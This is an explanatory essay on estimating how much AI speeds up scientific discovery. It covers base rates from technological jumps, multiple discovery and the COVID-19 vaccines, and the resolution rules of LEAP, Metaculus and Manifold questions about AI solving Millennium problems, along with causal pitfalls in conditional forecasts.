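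A jump's size also depends on the measure and the assumed trend. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in explosive power per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if growth was speeding up towards a limit, as data from the British navy suggest.

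Some jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Aircraft got faster and gained range year by year after 1903, but they couldn't compete with ships on the Atlantic until they could fly some 1,600 miles without landing. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners, so the speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped in one day after 16 years of gradual improvement in aircraft. Grace argues that anyone watching rockets in the 1950s could have predicted the missile jump in the same way. AI could produce similar jumps in science, since a model slightly too weak to complete a long proof may leave the problem unsolved until the next version completes it.

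Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with lasting changes of pace. About 15 of the trends sharply changed pace at some point, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year before its jump, and rose by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. The pyramids are a reason not to rely on this pattern, because after a century of ever taller pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Grace calls the link a quick observation that needs checking.

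### What a skewed sample can show

In the study, 32% of trends had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts treats this figure as a rough upper limit on the chance that a technology has such a jump, because its researchers were deliberately looking for large jumps. They gathered about 90 suggestions of possible jumps from friends, online appeals and the offer of a reward, and had not finished with around 50 of them. The group's account of its methods (AI Impacts, 2019) describes the resulting set as probably "heavily skewed" towards large jumps.

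The true figure could be closer to that limit than the skew suggests, because the researchers followed some trends for only part of their history and excluded jumps when the earlier data were too poor to establish a trend. For instance, the price of books fell sharply after printing arrived, but it had apparently also fallen sharply when paper replaced parchment, so printing did not qualify. Grace ended the project believing that large jumps were more common than she had thought, partly because the team found many where it hadn't expected them.

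Critics can also argue that the method misses sudden changes. A historian who searches the archives for long enough will often find some measure on which a revolution looks gradual, even though the people whose lives it changed may have had no warning.

For forecasting, the rate per year is more useful than the share of trends. On average, each trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps a year. If that rate is constant, a trend has a 1.5% chance of such a jump within fifteen years. If half the trends in a fair sample resemble these and the rest never jump, the chance for a trend picked at random from that sample is about 0.7%. A fair sample would start from a list compiled for another purpose, as a study of multiple invention did for inventions.

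### How long until someone else finds it?

When a discoverer dies young or chooses a different career, someone else may still make the discovery. Historians can look for evidence of this in discoveries that several people made independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them, including calculus and the theory of evolution by natural selection. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions become inevitable once the preconditions are in place, and that no single inventor is essential.

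In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that only one person seems to have made. The legal scholar Mark Lemley applies a similar view to patents in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*. He writes that surveys of hundreds of important technologies show that two or more teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time.

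If that were true of every discovery, AI could bring few of them forward by much, because another team would usually be only months behind. But a list of multiple discoveries can't show how common they are, because it leaves out discoveries that only one person made and those that everybody missed. Suppose each possible discovery has one successful discoverer on average during some period, and discoverers succeed independently. The Poisson distribution, the usual formula for counts of independent events, then gives two or more discoverers in 26% of cases, exactly one in 37%, and none in 37%. Historians could therefore find many multiple discoveries even if more than a third of possible discoveries had not been made.

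Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which researchers have barely identified because records rarely show how many people worked on the same problem and failed. If a funding agency cut what looked like wasteful duplication, a discovery might stop being inevitable, at least for a time. Merton also thought that others would eventually have made a scientific genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken a considerable number of lesser scientists.

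Later researchers tried to measure the rate of independent discovery, and Clancy reviews several attempts in *How common is independent discovery?*. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. In structural biology, where scientists deposit protein structures in a shared database before publication, 2.9% of proteins had independent discoverers. Disputes at the US patent office gave a far lower figure, about 0.02% of patents.

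Clancy converts these rates into waiting times. If a project takes a year and the chance that someone else publishes the idea stays at 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is 54% to 67%. By the formula used earlier, the median wait for a replacement would be 23 to 34 years. These figures describe an ordinary paper, and important ideas attract more people. In the protein data, the most popular group of related proteins drew nearly 50 times as many submissions as the median group. At an assumed rate of 10% a year for an important idea, the chance of a 20-year gap falls to 12%, and the median wait falls to 6.6 years.

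Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) also found that parallel effort was common among famous inventions. The paper used Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which its editors did not compile to illustrate multiple discovery. Of about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970, 105 had some kind of parallel effort, and 72 had more than one success or near-success. The share hardly changed over time. It is much higher than Clancy found for typical research, though Lemley's "almost all" looks too strong. Potter had to make difficult judgements about which efforts were independent and which failed attempts should count.

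One of Potter's cases shows why a parallel idea doesn't guarantee a quick replacement. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a kind of transistor in 1926, but the materials of the time were almost certainly too poor to make a working device. Bell Labs applied for its transistor patent in 1948. If Lilienfeld had never lived, the transistor would probably have arrived when it did, because it depended more on the materials than on the idea.

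In a newer test, *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that independently displaced the same earlier work in later citations. They found support for Merton's main idea, but the number of discoverers per discovery had a long tail, with a great many for a few discoveries, and didn't follow the Poisson distribution. An average rate is therefore a poor guide to any one discovery, since someone else would have made some discoveries almost at once and others perhaps not for decades.

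Political divisions are closer to an experiment. After the First World War began, Clancy reports, citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the titles of papers from the two sides grew less similar each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians worked partly in isolation. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years, and learned that Soviet scientists had already done a lot of work on it. Evidently, one side had found some useful results that the other still lacked decades later. But nobody has counted how many of the most important Soviet theorems American mathematicians had also proved, which a forecaster would need to know.

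Important ideas have a 10% chance a year of being discovered by someone else, while famous conjectures are resolved at a rate of less than 1% a year. The rates differ because the first covers only discoveries that somebody has already made, so the necessary methods existed. The second counts conjectures from when they are posed, and the methods needed to resolve them may be a century away. When AI makes a discovery using methods that many researchers already had, it may have brought the discovery forward by only a few years. If AI had to invent the method as well, the conjecture data are the better guide, and it could have brought the discovery forward by far longer.

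### A vaccine in eleven months

Science can also speed up because people decide to pay for it. The fastest recent case is the development of COVID-19 vaccines. Vaccines had commonly taken ten to fifteen years to develop, and the usual comparison for speed was the mumps vaccine. Maurice Hilleman of Merck collected the mumps virus in 1963, and American regulators licensed the vaccine at the end of 1967. The first measles vaccine was licensed nine years after researchers isolated the virus in 1954. The first malaria vaccine recommended by the World Health Organization took more than three decades to develop.

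Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. Pfizer and BioNTech had an authorised vaccine less than eleven months later, sooner than many experts had forecast.

| Step in 2020 | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists publish the genome | 10 January | |
| First volunteers receive a candidate vaccine | 23 April | 104 |
| The large trial begins | 27 July | 95 |
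| The companies report the final efficacy result | 18 November | 114 |
| Britain authorises the vaccine | 2 December | 14 |

This was about five times as fast as the mumps vaccine and more than ten times as fast as a typical vaccine. Design took very little of the time. Moderna, an American company with a similar vaccine, had settled on its genetic sequence by 13 January, three days after the genome appeared. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 343 days after the genome appeared. A computer that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved at most three of those days.

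Most of the time saved came from elsewhere:

- Early research was largely finished. Scientists had studied two related coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, and had found in work on MERS how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. Others had spent decades learning to use messenger RNA, the molecule that carries the vaccine's instructions into cells.
- Companies overlapped stages that normally follow one another. Pfizer and BioNTech combined the second and third phases of testing in one trial, and regulators reviewed data as they arrived.
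- Manufacturers built up production before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Governments placed large orders in advance and carried much of the financial risk.
- The pandemic itself shortened the trial. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 44,000 people and needed only 170 cases of COVID-19 for their final analysis. With a rarer disease, those cases would have taken far longer to appear.

Some waiting remained because volunteers needed two doses three weeks apart, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted a median of at least two months of safety data after the second dose. The measured development time also depends on the end point. The FDA gave the Pfizer vaccine full approval only in August 2021, 19 months after the genome appeared. Counting from January 2020 also leaves out all the earlier work on coronaviruses and messenger RNA, without which the same money would have sped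 up development much less.

The COVID-19 vaccines are evidence that a project can run five times faster than its best predecessor with little help from AI. If governments give an AI-assisted project emergency funding, part of any speedup will come from the funding. But this example was chosen because it succeeded. Scientists identified HIV in the early 1980s, and four decades of well-funded research had produced no licensed vaccine by 2025. A base rate for crash programmes has to include HIV and the "war on cancer" that President Nixon launched in 1971, as well as COVID-19.

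### A baseline that may be falling

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, gives reasons to doubt that the rate of discovery without AI has been constant. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of some output divided by the number of researchers, adjusted for their cost. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of more than 18.

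"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also found falling research productivity in crop yields, medicine and the economy as a whole. Since the 1930s, American research effort had risen 23-fold while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years on average.

If that trend continues, a forecaster estimating a baseline without AI has to assume how many people will work on the problem, not just project the past rate of discovery. For the 117-year conjecture, for example, if effort stays the same and the hazard rate halves every 13 years, the chance of a solution within fifteen years drops from 8.5% to 5.9%, and the chance that anyone ever solves it is about 11%. If the number of researchers grows fast enough to offset the decline, the fifteen-year chance stays at 8.5%.

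The decline also means that AI could be raising productivity even if productivity stays flat. Suppose productivity would have halved every 13 years without AI. After ten years it would be at 59% of its present level. If AI instead keeps it level, productivity will be 1.7 times what it would have been without AI, although a chart would show no improvement. To meet the Genesis Mission's target of doubling productivity within a decade, AI would have to raise it to 3.4 times the level without AI. Comparing science before and after AI arrived would miss much of this contribution. Such a comparison could also overstate AI's contribution if governments hired many more researchers in the same years and observers credited AI with the extra results.

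It is less clear whether the decline applies to separate discoveries. Bloom and colleagues measured growth in percentages, and doubling the number of transistors on a modern chip adds far more of them than a doubling did in 1971, so percentage growth per researcher can fall without breakthroughs per researcher falling too. The conjecture data also showed no clear fall in the hazard rate, though they were too sparse to rule one out. A forecaster could reasonably use a constant baseline for a mathematical problem and a declining one for chips or drugs, where the evidence of decline is more direct.

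### How the reference class changes the answer

The table shows how soon scientists might settle an important open question, ignoring AI, if each of the rates from this section stays constant. The last column shows how much earlier the median date would be if AI doubled the hazard rate.

| Reference class | Chance per year | Chance within 15 years | Median wait | Advance if AI doubles the hazard rate |
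|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium problems, counted from when they were posed | 0.17% | 2.5% | 418 years | 209 years |
| Wikipedia conjectures, Bergal's fit | 0.59% | 8.5% | 117 years | 58.5 years |
| Millennium problems, counted from 2000 | 0.65% | 9.3% | 106 years | 53 years |
| Wikipedia conjectures, Hisano and Sornette's fit | 1% | 14% | 69 years | 35 years |
| Ideas behind ordinary papers | 2.5% | 32% | 27 years | 14 years |
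| Important ideas within reach of current methods | 10% | 79% | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |

With the same assumed effect of AI in every row, the chance of a breakthrough within fifteen years ranges from 2.5% to 79%, and the advance ranges from 3.3 years to 209. The first row is the least credible, for the reasons given above, but even without it the advance varies by a factor of nearly 18, which may well be larger than the disagreements about AI.

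Facts about the question can narrow the choice of class. Several teams reporting partial results would suggest the bottom row, especially if specialists agree on which steps are missing. A question that has gone decades without a promising approach belongs closer to the conjectures. Many cases will fall in between, and for those, averaging the probabilities from two or three classes is better than picking one. For example, giving equal weight to Bergal's conjectures and to important ideas within reach yields a 44% chance within fifteen years.

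Forecasters should choose the classes and weights before they calculate AI's effect. Otherwise a company could claim that its model sped up the proof of a theorem by decades by comparing it with conjectures that took centuries to prove, while a rival could get three years for the same theorem by comparing it with ideas that several teams were about to publish.

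## How can the claim be written so that it can be settled?

After choosing a reference class and a starting probability, a forecaster still needs rules for deciding, years later, whether the claim came true. Such rules are hard to write, as a question from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) shows. LEAP is a monthly survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Its participants are computer scientists, economists, company staff, policy specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments). In August and September 2025, FRI asked all of them how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem.

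### The official wording

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the full rules. Panelists answered for deadlines at the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. For a "Yes", the Clay Mathematics Institute must issue "credible reports" of a solution by AI, or by humans "who testify to substantial AI assistance". The Forecasting Research Institute asks five mathematicians who specialise in the problem's field whether the assistance was substantial. At least three must agree that AI's contribution was original and important and "likely could not have been produced without the AI". If there is no credible report from the Clay Institute, the answer is "No".

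These rules are more precise than most claims about AI and science. They specify the problems, the dates and the kind of judge, and they exclude results where AI only edited the prose or found a reference.

The last clause of the statement is a counterfactual with no time limit. Suppose a team proves the Hodge conjecture in 2029 with the help of a lemma from an AI system, and all five mathematicians think people would have found that lemma by about 2040. They should disagree with the statement if "could not have been produced" means "ever", but agree if it means "by 2029". Few important AI contributions would pass on the first reading, but almost any would pass on the second, because mathematicians used to settle famous conjectures at a rate of 1% a year or less.

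The verdict of a five-person panel also depends a good deal on who happens to be picked. If 60% of the specialists in a field would agree with the statement, a random panel of five will have a majority in favour 68% of the time. If only 40% would agree, it will still have a majority in favour 32% of the time. With fifteen judges, the 68% would rise to 79%.

Some of the disagreement between panelists' forecasts came from how they interpreted the question's wording. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), those who gave high probabilities tended to count any meaningful acceleration of joint research by humans and AI. Those who gave low ones tended to read "substantially assist" more strictly, and one pointed to the "without the AI" clause.

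### A 2% forecast that had little to do with AI

The prize rules matter more than the five mathematicians for the nearest deadline. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) allows an award only after the solution has appeared in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, or an approved equivalent, at least two more years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept the result. If the institute decides to examine the solution in detail, it appoints a committee of at least three people to do so.

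Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper, describes how these rules shaped his answer in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Mayland took "solved" to mean that the Clay Mathematics Institute had declared the problem solved. For that to happen by the end of 2027, someone would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025, only a few months after the survey, and the Clay Institute would have had to approve it almost as soon as the two years were up. Mayland therefore gave a 2% chance for 2027, and would have given about the same if he had been certain that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, which allowed more time for publication and approval.

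Mayland liked this detail because it would help his Brier score. If the answer for 2027 is "No", a forecast of 2% scores 0.0004, while the median expert's forecast of 10% scores 0.01. A forecaster who reads the prize rules carefully can therefore beat the experts on this deadline without knowing anything about AI.

To illustrate the effect of the waiting period, suppose that from September 2025 the publication of a correct, AI-assisted solution to at least one of the remaining problems has a constant hazard rate of 10% a year. The last column uses a seven-year wait from publication to award, as with the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem for which a prize has been awarded so far.

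| Deadline (end of year) | Solution published | Published, and two years have passed | Published, and seven years have passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 21% | 3% | 0% |
| 2030 | 41% | 28% | 0% |
| 2040 | 78% | 74% | 57% |

Mayland's reading is natural, but the LEAP question calls for credible reports of a solution and does not mention an award. Two weeks after a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis was announced, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) described the announcement as "a moment of enormous historic significance". It added that a rigorous human understanding of the proof had yet to come, and that an "unhurried" evaluation was still valuable. One judge could treat this as a credible report that AI had found a solution, while another could insist on waiting until at least 2028. A sentence in the question stating whether a prize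 was necessary would have prevented the dispute.

If the Clay Mathematics Institute decides whether a problem has been solved, the verdict comes from mathematicians outside the AI companies, but the institute may never give one. It takes no submissions, does not explain its decisions and normally keeps its deliberations confidential for fifty years. It can also withhold a prize if it can't decide who deserves the credit. After announcing its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, OpenAI said it did not intend to seek the prize, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. If a company never places a proof in a suitable publication, the institute's two-year waiting period never starts, and LEAP could count a solved problem as unsolved because its default is "No".

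The simplest fix is to set separate deadlines for the event and for the decision on whether it happened. FRI could have asked whether anyone would post a solution by the end of 2027 that the institute, or a panel of specialists, would accept by the end of 2031. The judges would have had time to check the solution, so the forecast would have depended on the mathematics rather than on how quickly they worked.

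### Requiring the AI to work alone

The hardest part of resolving LEAP's question is deciding how much help is substantial. The Metaculus forecasting question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) avoids this judgment by requiring an AI system to settle a Millennium problem while "operating independently". A peer-reviewed mathematics journal must also publish the result. A proof that a problem is undecidable, meaning the usual axioms can neither prove nor disprove it, counts too, while LEAP's wording leaves that case open.

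Requiring AI to make a breakthrough "independently" may exclude most of what it does in practice. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper lists the company as its author but acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked together. People might have chosen the problem, suggested an approach or picked out the promising attempts, and forecasters can reasonably disagree about which of these would mean the AI did not work independently. Under a strict rule, AI could be necessary to every major proof for a decade and the claim would still not resolve "Yes".

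Metaculus asks for a range of dates, which yields more information than a probability for a single deadline. The median date from 17 forecasters was December 2035, and they gave a 7.3% chance that a proof would come after January 2070 or never. But the scale starts in January 2030 and groups all earlier dates together. That group held 26.5% of the probability, and the answers don't show whether forecasters expected a proof in 2026 or in 2029.

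*Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), posted on Metaculus, leaves timing out of the main question. In November 2025 the site's forecasters gave AI a 38% chance of solving the next problem. That figure gives a rough estimate of the hazard ratio, but not of when the next solution will come. Suppose people solve these problems at a rate b and AI systems, working separately, at a rate a. The chance that the next solution comes from AI is then a/(a + b). If that is 38%, the combined rate is 1/(1 − 0.38), or about 1.6 times the human rate. The estimate assumes that AI neither helps human mathematicians nor draws them away from the problems, and both assumptions are doubtful.

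### A fixed list of 129 conjectures

Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* is a prediction market, where people trade on the outcome and the price serves as a probability. The list is the set of open problems in a Wikipedia article as it stood on 1 August 2025, so nobody can add an easy conjecture after AI has proved it. The deadline applies to the day someone posts the proof, and the market stays open long enough for mathematicians to dispute it, which is the fix that LEAP's question needed.

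A long list also produces answers sooner. If each conjecture has a 0.59% chance of being settled in a given year, as Bergal estimated, the chance that somebody settles at least one of 129 that year, with or without AI, is 53%. But a "Yes" then shows mainly that AI could solve the easiest item, and the items range from the Riemann hypothesis to puzzles that few mathematicians work on. The choice of source also affects which problems count. Wikipedia's list covers conjectures, so it includes the Riemann hypothesis, the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture but omits Navier–Stokes, P versus NP and Yang–Mills. The Navier–Stokes proof therefore had no bearing on the market.

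The Manifold market handles collaboration by requiring AI to do more than 90% of the work. Humans may rewrite a complete AI proof in more readable prose without affecting how the market resolves. But the share of work is hard to measure, because an AI system might write 95% of the pages after a mathematician supplies the one idea that makes them possible. In March 2026 the market's creator added a rule that a proof might count as a collaboration if it depends on a human-written article less than three months old. For entries that cover several statements, such as "Kaplansky conjectures", the creator also began requiring a proof of every part or of the strongest version. Both additions are sensible, but they slightly changed the event that existing traders had bet on.

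The rules also refer to a "valid proof" without making clear whether a disproof counts. That ambiguity could easily decide the outcome, because many of the conjectures in Jin and colleagues' records turned out to be false. The market's prices were also inconsistent at one point, implying a 68% chance of success before 2032 but 66% before 2033. The second figure can't correctly be lower, because any success before 2032 is also a success before 2033.

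### What counts as an AI-discovered drug?

The event being forecast is harder to define in medicine than in mathematics, where mathematicians can at least agree on whether a theorem has a proof. LEAP also asked what share of sales of recently approved American drugs would come from "AI-discovered drugs" in 2027, 2030 and 2040. Murphy and colleagues define these as drugs that owe their development to "significant use of AI techniques" in processes that probably would not have occurred without AI capabilities from after 2022. FRI staff will look for such use in the companies' accounts of how they found each drug. If those accounts don't settle the question, a majority of at least five specialists will decide.

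Unlike a yes-or-no question, a share of sales can show gradual change, and it gives more weight to drugs that many people buy. But it depends heavily on luck, because one very successful drug can outweigh twenty modest ones. It also relies on companies' own accounts of AI's role. A start-up looking for investors has a reason to exaggerate that role, while an established company may keep quiet about its methods.

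LEAP reports that most panelists who forecast high shares read "AI-discovered" broadly. Those who forecast low shares questioned whether narrow tools such as random forests, a statistical method much older than ChatGPT, would count. The background notes may have contributed to the confusion. They mentioned 67 "AI-discovered" molecules in clinical trials by December 2023, most of which must have come from work that began before the AI in LEAP's definition existed. They also gave an average of 10.5 years from the first human trial to approval. At that pace, a drug that entered trials in January 2024 would reach the market in mid-2034. So for 2027 and 2030, the answer to LEAP's question depends as much on the definition as on AI, just as the answer to the Millennium question for 2027 depended on the prize rules.

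### Trying the rules on invented cases

Question writers can find many of these problems in advance by inventing discoveries and checking what each set of rules would make of them.

| Invented discovery | LEAP's Millennium question | Metaculus, AI working alone | Manifold, 129 conjectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone proves the Hodge conjecture, and nobody sends the proof to a journal | No, unless the Clay Mathematics Institute reports it anyway | No | Yes, once most mathematicians accept it |
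| Mathematicians and AI share the work of settling P versus NP, and a journal publishes it | Yes, if the institute reports it and three of five specialists agree | No | No |
| AI alone proves the Goldbach conjecture | No | No | Yes, once most mathematicians accept it |

All three would be historic, but none would get a "Yes" on every question. A question writer could do better by splitting the claim into three parts. The first would cover the mathematics, for example: "By 31 December 2030, will anyone post a proof or disproof of one of these statements that at least five of seven named specialists accept by the end of 2032?" For the second, judges would assess AI's share of the work using records of who or what produced each step. The third part is the hardest to settle. It needs numerical estimates of how likely the solution would have been without AI, or how much later it would have come,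 instead of a vote on whether it "could not have been produced".

### Why two conditional forecasts are not enough

The difference between two conditional forecasts usually doesn't measure AI's effect on the chance of a breakthrough. If forecasters estimate that chance given that strong AI arrives by a certain date, and again given that it doesn't, they are comparing worlds that probably differ in other ways as well.

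This example uses invented numbers to show how large the error can be. There is a 50% chance of a research boom, with generous funding for every field. Strong AI has an 80% chance of arriving in a boom and a 20% chance otherwise. In a boom, the chance of a breakthrough is 40% with strong AI and 35% without it. Without a boom, the chance is 10% with strong AI and 5% without it. Strong AI therefore adds 5 percentage points with or without a boom. The expected counts in 1,000 possible futures are as follows.

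| | Futures with strong AI | Of these, with a breakthrough | Futures without strong AI | Of these, with a breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 400 | 160 | 100 | 35 |
| No boom | 100 | 10 | 400 | 20 |
| Total | 500 | 170 (34%) | 500 | 55 (11%) |

A perfectly accurate forecaster would answer 34% with strong AI and 11% without it, a gap of 23 points. AI causes only 5 of those points. The other 18 arise because 80% of the futures with strong AI have a boom, compared with 20% of those without it, and a boom adds 30 points to the chance of a breakthrough ((0.8 − 0.2) × 30 = 18). The earlier formula gives a hazard ratio of 3.6 for the conditional forecasts, but 1.3 for the true causal figures, which are 25% with strong AI and 20% without.

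Statisticians write the conditional forecast as P(breakthrough | strong AI), the share of futures with strong AI that also have a breakthrough. They write the causal quantity as P(breakthrough | do(strong AI)), where "do" means that someone brings about strong AI without changing the chance of a boom. To get from conditional forecasts to the causal effect, a forecaster can estimate AI's effect separately with and without a boom, then average the two estimates, weighted by the probability of each case: 0.5 × (40 − 35) + 0.5 × (10 − 5) = 5 points.

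This works only if the forecaster knows what causes what. Suppose strong AI comes first and attracts the money, raising the chance of a boom from 20% to 80%. Every number in the table stays the same, but strong AI now causes the entire 23-point difference, and holding the boom fixed would hide most of its effect. So even accurate conditional forecasts can't show whether the effect is 5 points or 23. In reality, the causation probably runs both ways, since funding builds AI and success in AI attracts funding, so the effect is probably somewhere in between.

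### A pilot with conditional forecasts

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, tried the conditional design in a pilot with FRI in 2025. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast. This would count as having happened if "effective compute" grew by at least the same factor in a two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute combines the computing power used to build a model with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms are twice as efficient, effective compute has grown fourfold.

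The forecasters first gave a probability with no conditions, then one for each of several hypothetical developments:

- With no conditions, the median was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.
- If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended research projects that take a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%.
- If AI beat humans at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, neither group thought this would be very informative.
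- If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought the acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

Many participants already expected AI to master the RE-Bench tasks by 2027, which explains the result, since a condition that someone expects can't raise their forecast by much. If a person gives the condition a 95% chance and the acceleration a 20% chance, their forecast for acceleration if the condition is met can be at most 0.20/0.95, or about 21%. Conditions are most useful when forecasters are unsure whether they will occur.

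The groups' forecasts were 12 points apart, but only 2.5 points apart on the condition that AI succeeds at month-long projects. The pilot was meant to find evidence that would settle most of their disagreement in this way, and conditional forecasts suit that purpose well. But the rise in the superforecasters' forecast from 8% to 18% isn't an estimate of how much AI researchers would speed up progress. A world with such capable AI in 2027 would probably also have seen heavy spending on chips, which speeds up progress by itself.

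The 8% forecast is an average over both outcomes, not the forecast for a world in which AI falls short. If a superforecaster who gave 8% overall and 18% for the case where AI beats humans on the projects thought that case had a 30% chance, their forecast for the case where AI falls short would have to be about 3.7%, because 0.3 × 18 + 0.7 × 3.7 ≈ 8. The difference between the two cases would then be about 14 points, instead of the 10 points between 18% and 8%.

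METR calls the results suggestive. The sample was tiny, the experts were not representative of their field, and answers to several questions differed by factors of a thousand or more. Some participants also seem to have understood the concepts differently, despite careful definitions. Agreement on one question did not mean the two groups agreed on others. Even assuming a threefold acceleration, they remained far apart on the risk of extreme societal events, such as world energy use halving or doubling within a year.

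### Letting chance set the condition

In the boom example, the conditional forecasts misstate the effect of strong AI because it arrives more often in good times. If a coin toss decided whether it arrived, strong AI would be equally common with and without a boom, and the conditional forecasts would be 25% and 20%, which differ by the true 5 points. Nobody can randomize the arrival of AI in the world, but a funder can randomly choose which research groups get access to a particular system. Before the draw, forecasters would give two probabilities for each group, one with access and one without. The funder would then score the one that matches the result of the draw. Across many groups, this would build a record of how accurate both kinds of forecast are.

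To detect a rise from 20% to 25% with the usual standards (an 80% chance of finding the effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm), the funder would need nearly 1,100 problems in each half of the experiment. There are only seven Millennium Prize Problems, so the method suits modest research questions better than historic breakthroughs. It also measures the effect of giving some groups access while the others can still read what those groups publish.

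An easier version leaves most decisions to people. Suppose a laboratory must decide whether to pay for an AI system for each of its projects. It could announce that a lottery will decide for one project in ten, that managers will decide for the rest, and that only forecasts for the lottery projects will be scored. Forecasters then have no reason to allow for managers' habit of giving AI to the most promising projects. The forecasts for all the projects are therefore estimates of cause and effect, even though nine in ten are never scored.

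### Asking for two curves

For discoveries that no lottery can reach, a question writer can at least ask for more than two numbers. A forecaster could give the chance of a discovery by several dates, once for AI as it will really develop and once for AI frozen at its December 2026 level. Here is an invented answer:

| By the end of | With further AI progress | With AI frozen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
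| 2030 | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| 2035 | 45% | 25% | 20 points |
| 2040 | 65% | 40% | 25 points |

Reading across gives the effect as a change in probability, and reading down gives it in years. With frozen AI, the chance reaches 25% in 2035. With further progress, it reaches 25% around 2031, four years earlier, if it rises evenly between the dates. It reaches 40% in 2034 instead of 2040, six years earlier. The forecaster evidently does not believe that AI brings every date forward by the same number of years. The hazard ratio is about 2.1 at all three dates, which is consistent with AI multiplying the hazard by a constant factor. A single pair of probabilities for 2035 could not have shown this, or revealed errors such as the falling price on Manifold.

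A forecaster can also give dates for fixed probabilities, such as the year by which the chance of a discovery reaches 25%. LEAP scores these dates with unequal penalties for early and late errors. At the 25% mark, the penalty is 0.75 for each year the date is too late and 0.25 for each year it is too early. If a forecaster names 2031, the penalty is 1.5 if the discovery comes in 2029 and 1 if it comes in 2035. Forecasters get the best expected score by naming the date they really believe in. For discoveries that may take decades, asking for probabilities by fixed dates is more practical, because a judge can score the 2030 probability in 2031 even if the discovery hasn't happened.

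Nobody can ever score the frozen curve, or any other forecast about a world without AI, so a forecaster who wants AI to look impressive can draw the curve as low as they like.

### Scoring by agreement

Forecasts about a world that never occurs can be scored against other people's forecasts. In reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and others described in 2021, forecasters predict the median answer of another group with a good record. If the other group's median is 20% and a forecaster answers 30%, the score, calculated like a Brier score, is (0.3 − 0.2)², or 0.01. The two groups must not communicate. A forecaster who expects the other group to work hard and reason well then has a reason to do the same, since the truth is the most obvious answer for careful people to converge on. Murphy and colleagues list the method as a candidate for questions that facts can't settle. In November 2025 FRI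 was still running experiments to choose between the candidates.

Forecasts of what a panel will think are easy to misreport. LEAP asked what percentage of its panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI's development. The experts' average answer was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who is sure that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate" sees no chance that "rapid" will be the majority view. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after readers objected.

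Reciprocal scoring rewards agreement, even when both groups make the same mistake. Suppose both groups are given the boom example and mistake the gap between the conditional forecasts for AI's effect. Both answer 23 points and get a perfect score, while a forecaster who works out the true answer of 5 points is penalised (0.23 − 0.05)², or about 0.032. Forecasters are also penalised for using relevant knowledge that the other group lacks. For example, a specialist who knows that a rival team had almost finished the proof without AI would score better by leaving that knowledge out of the forecast.

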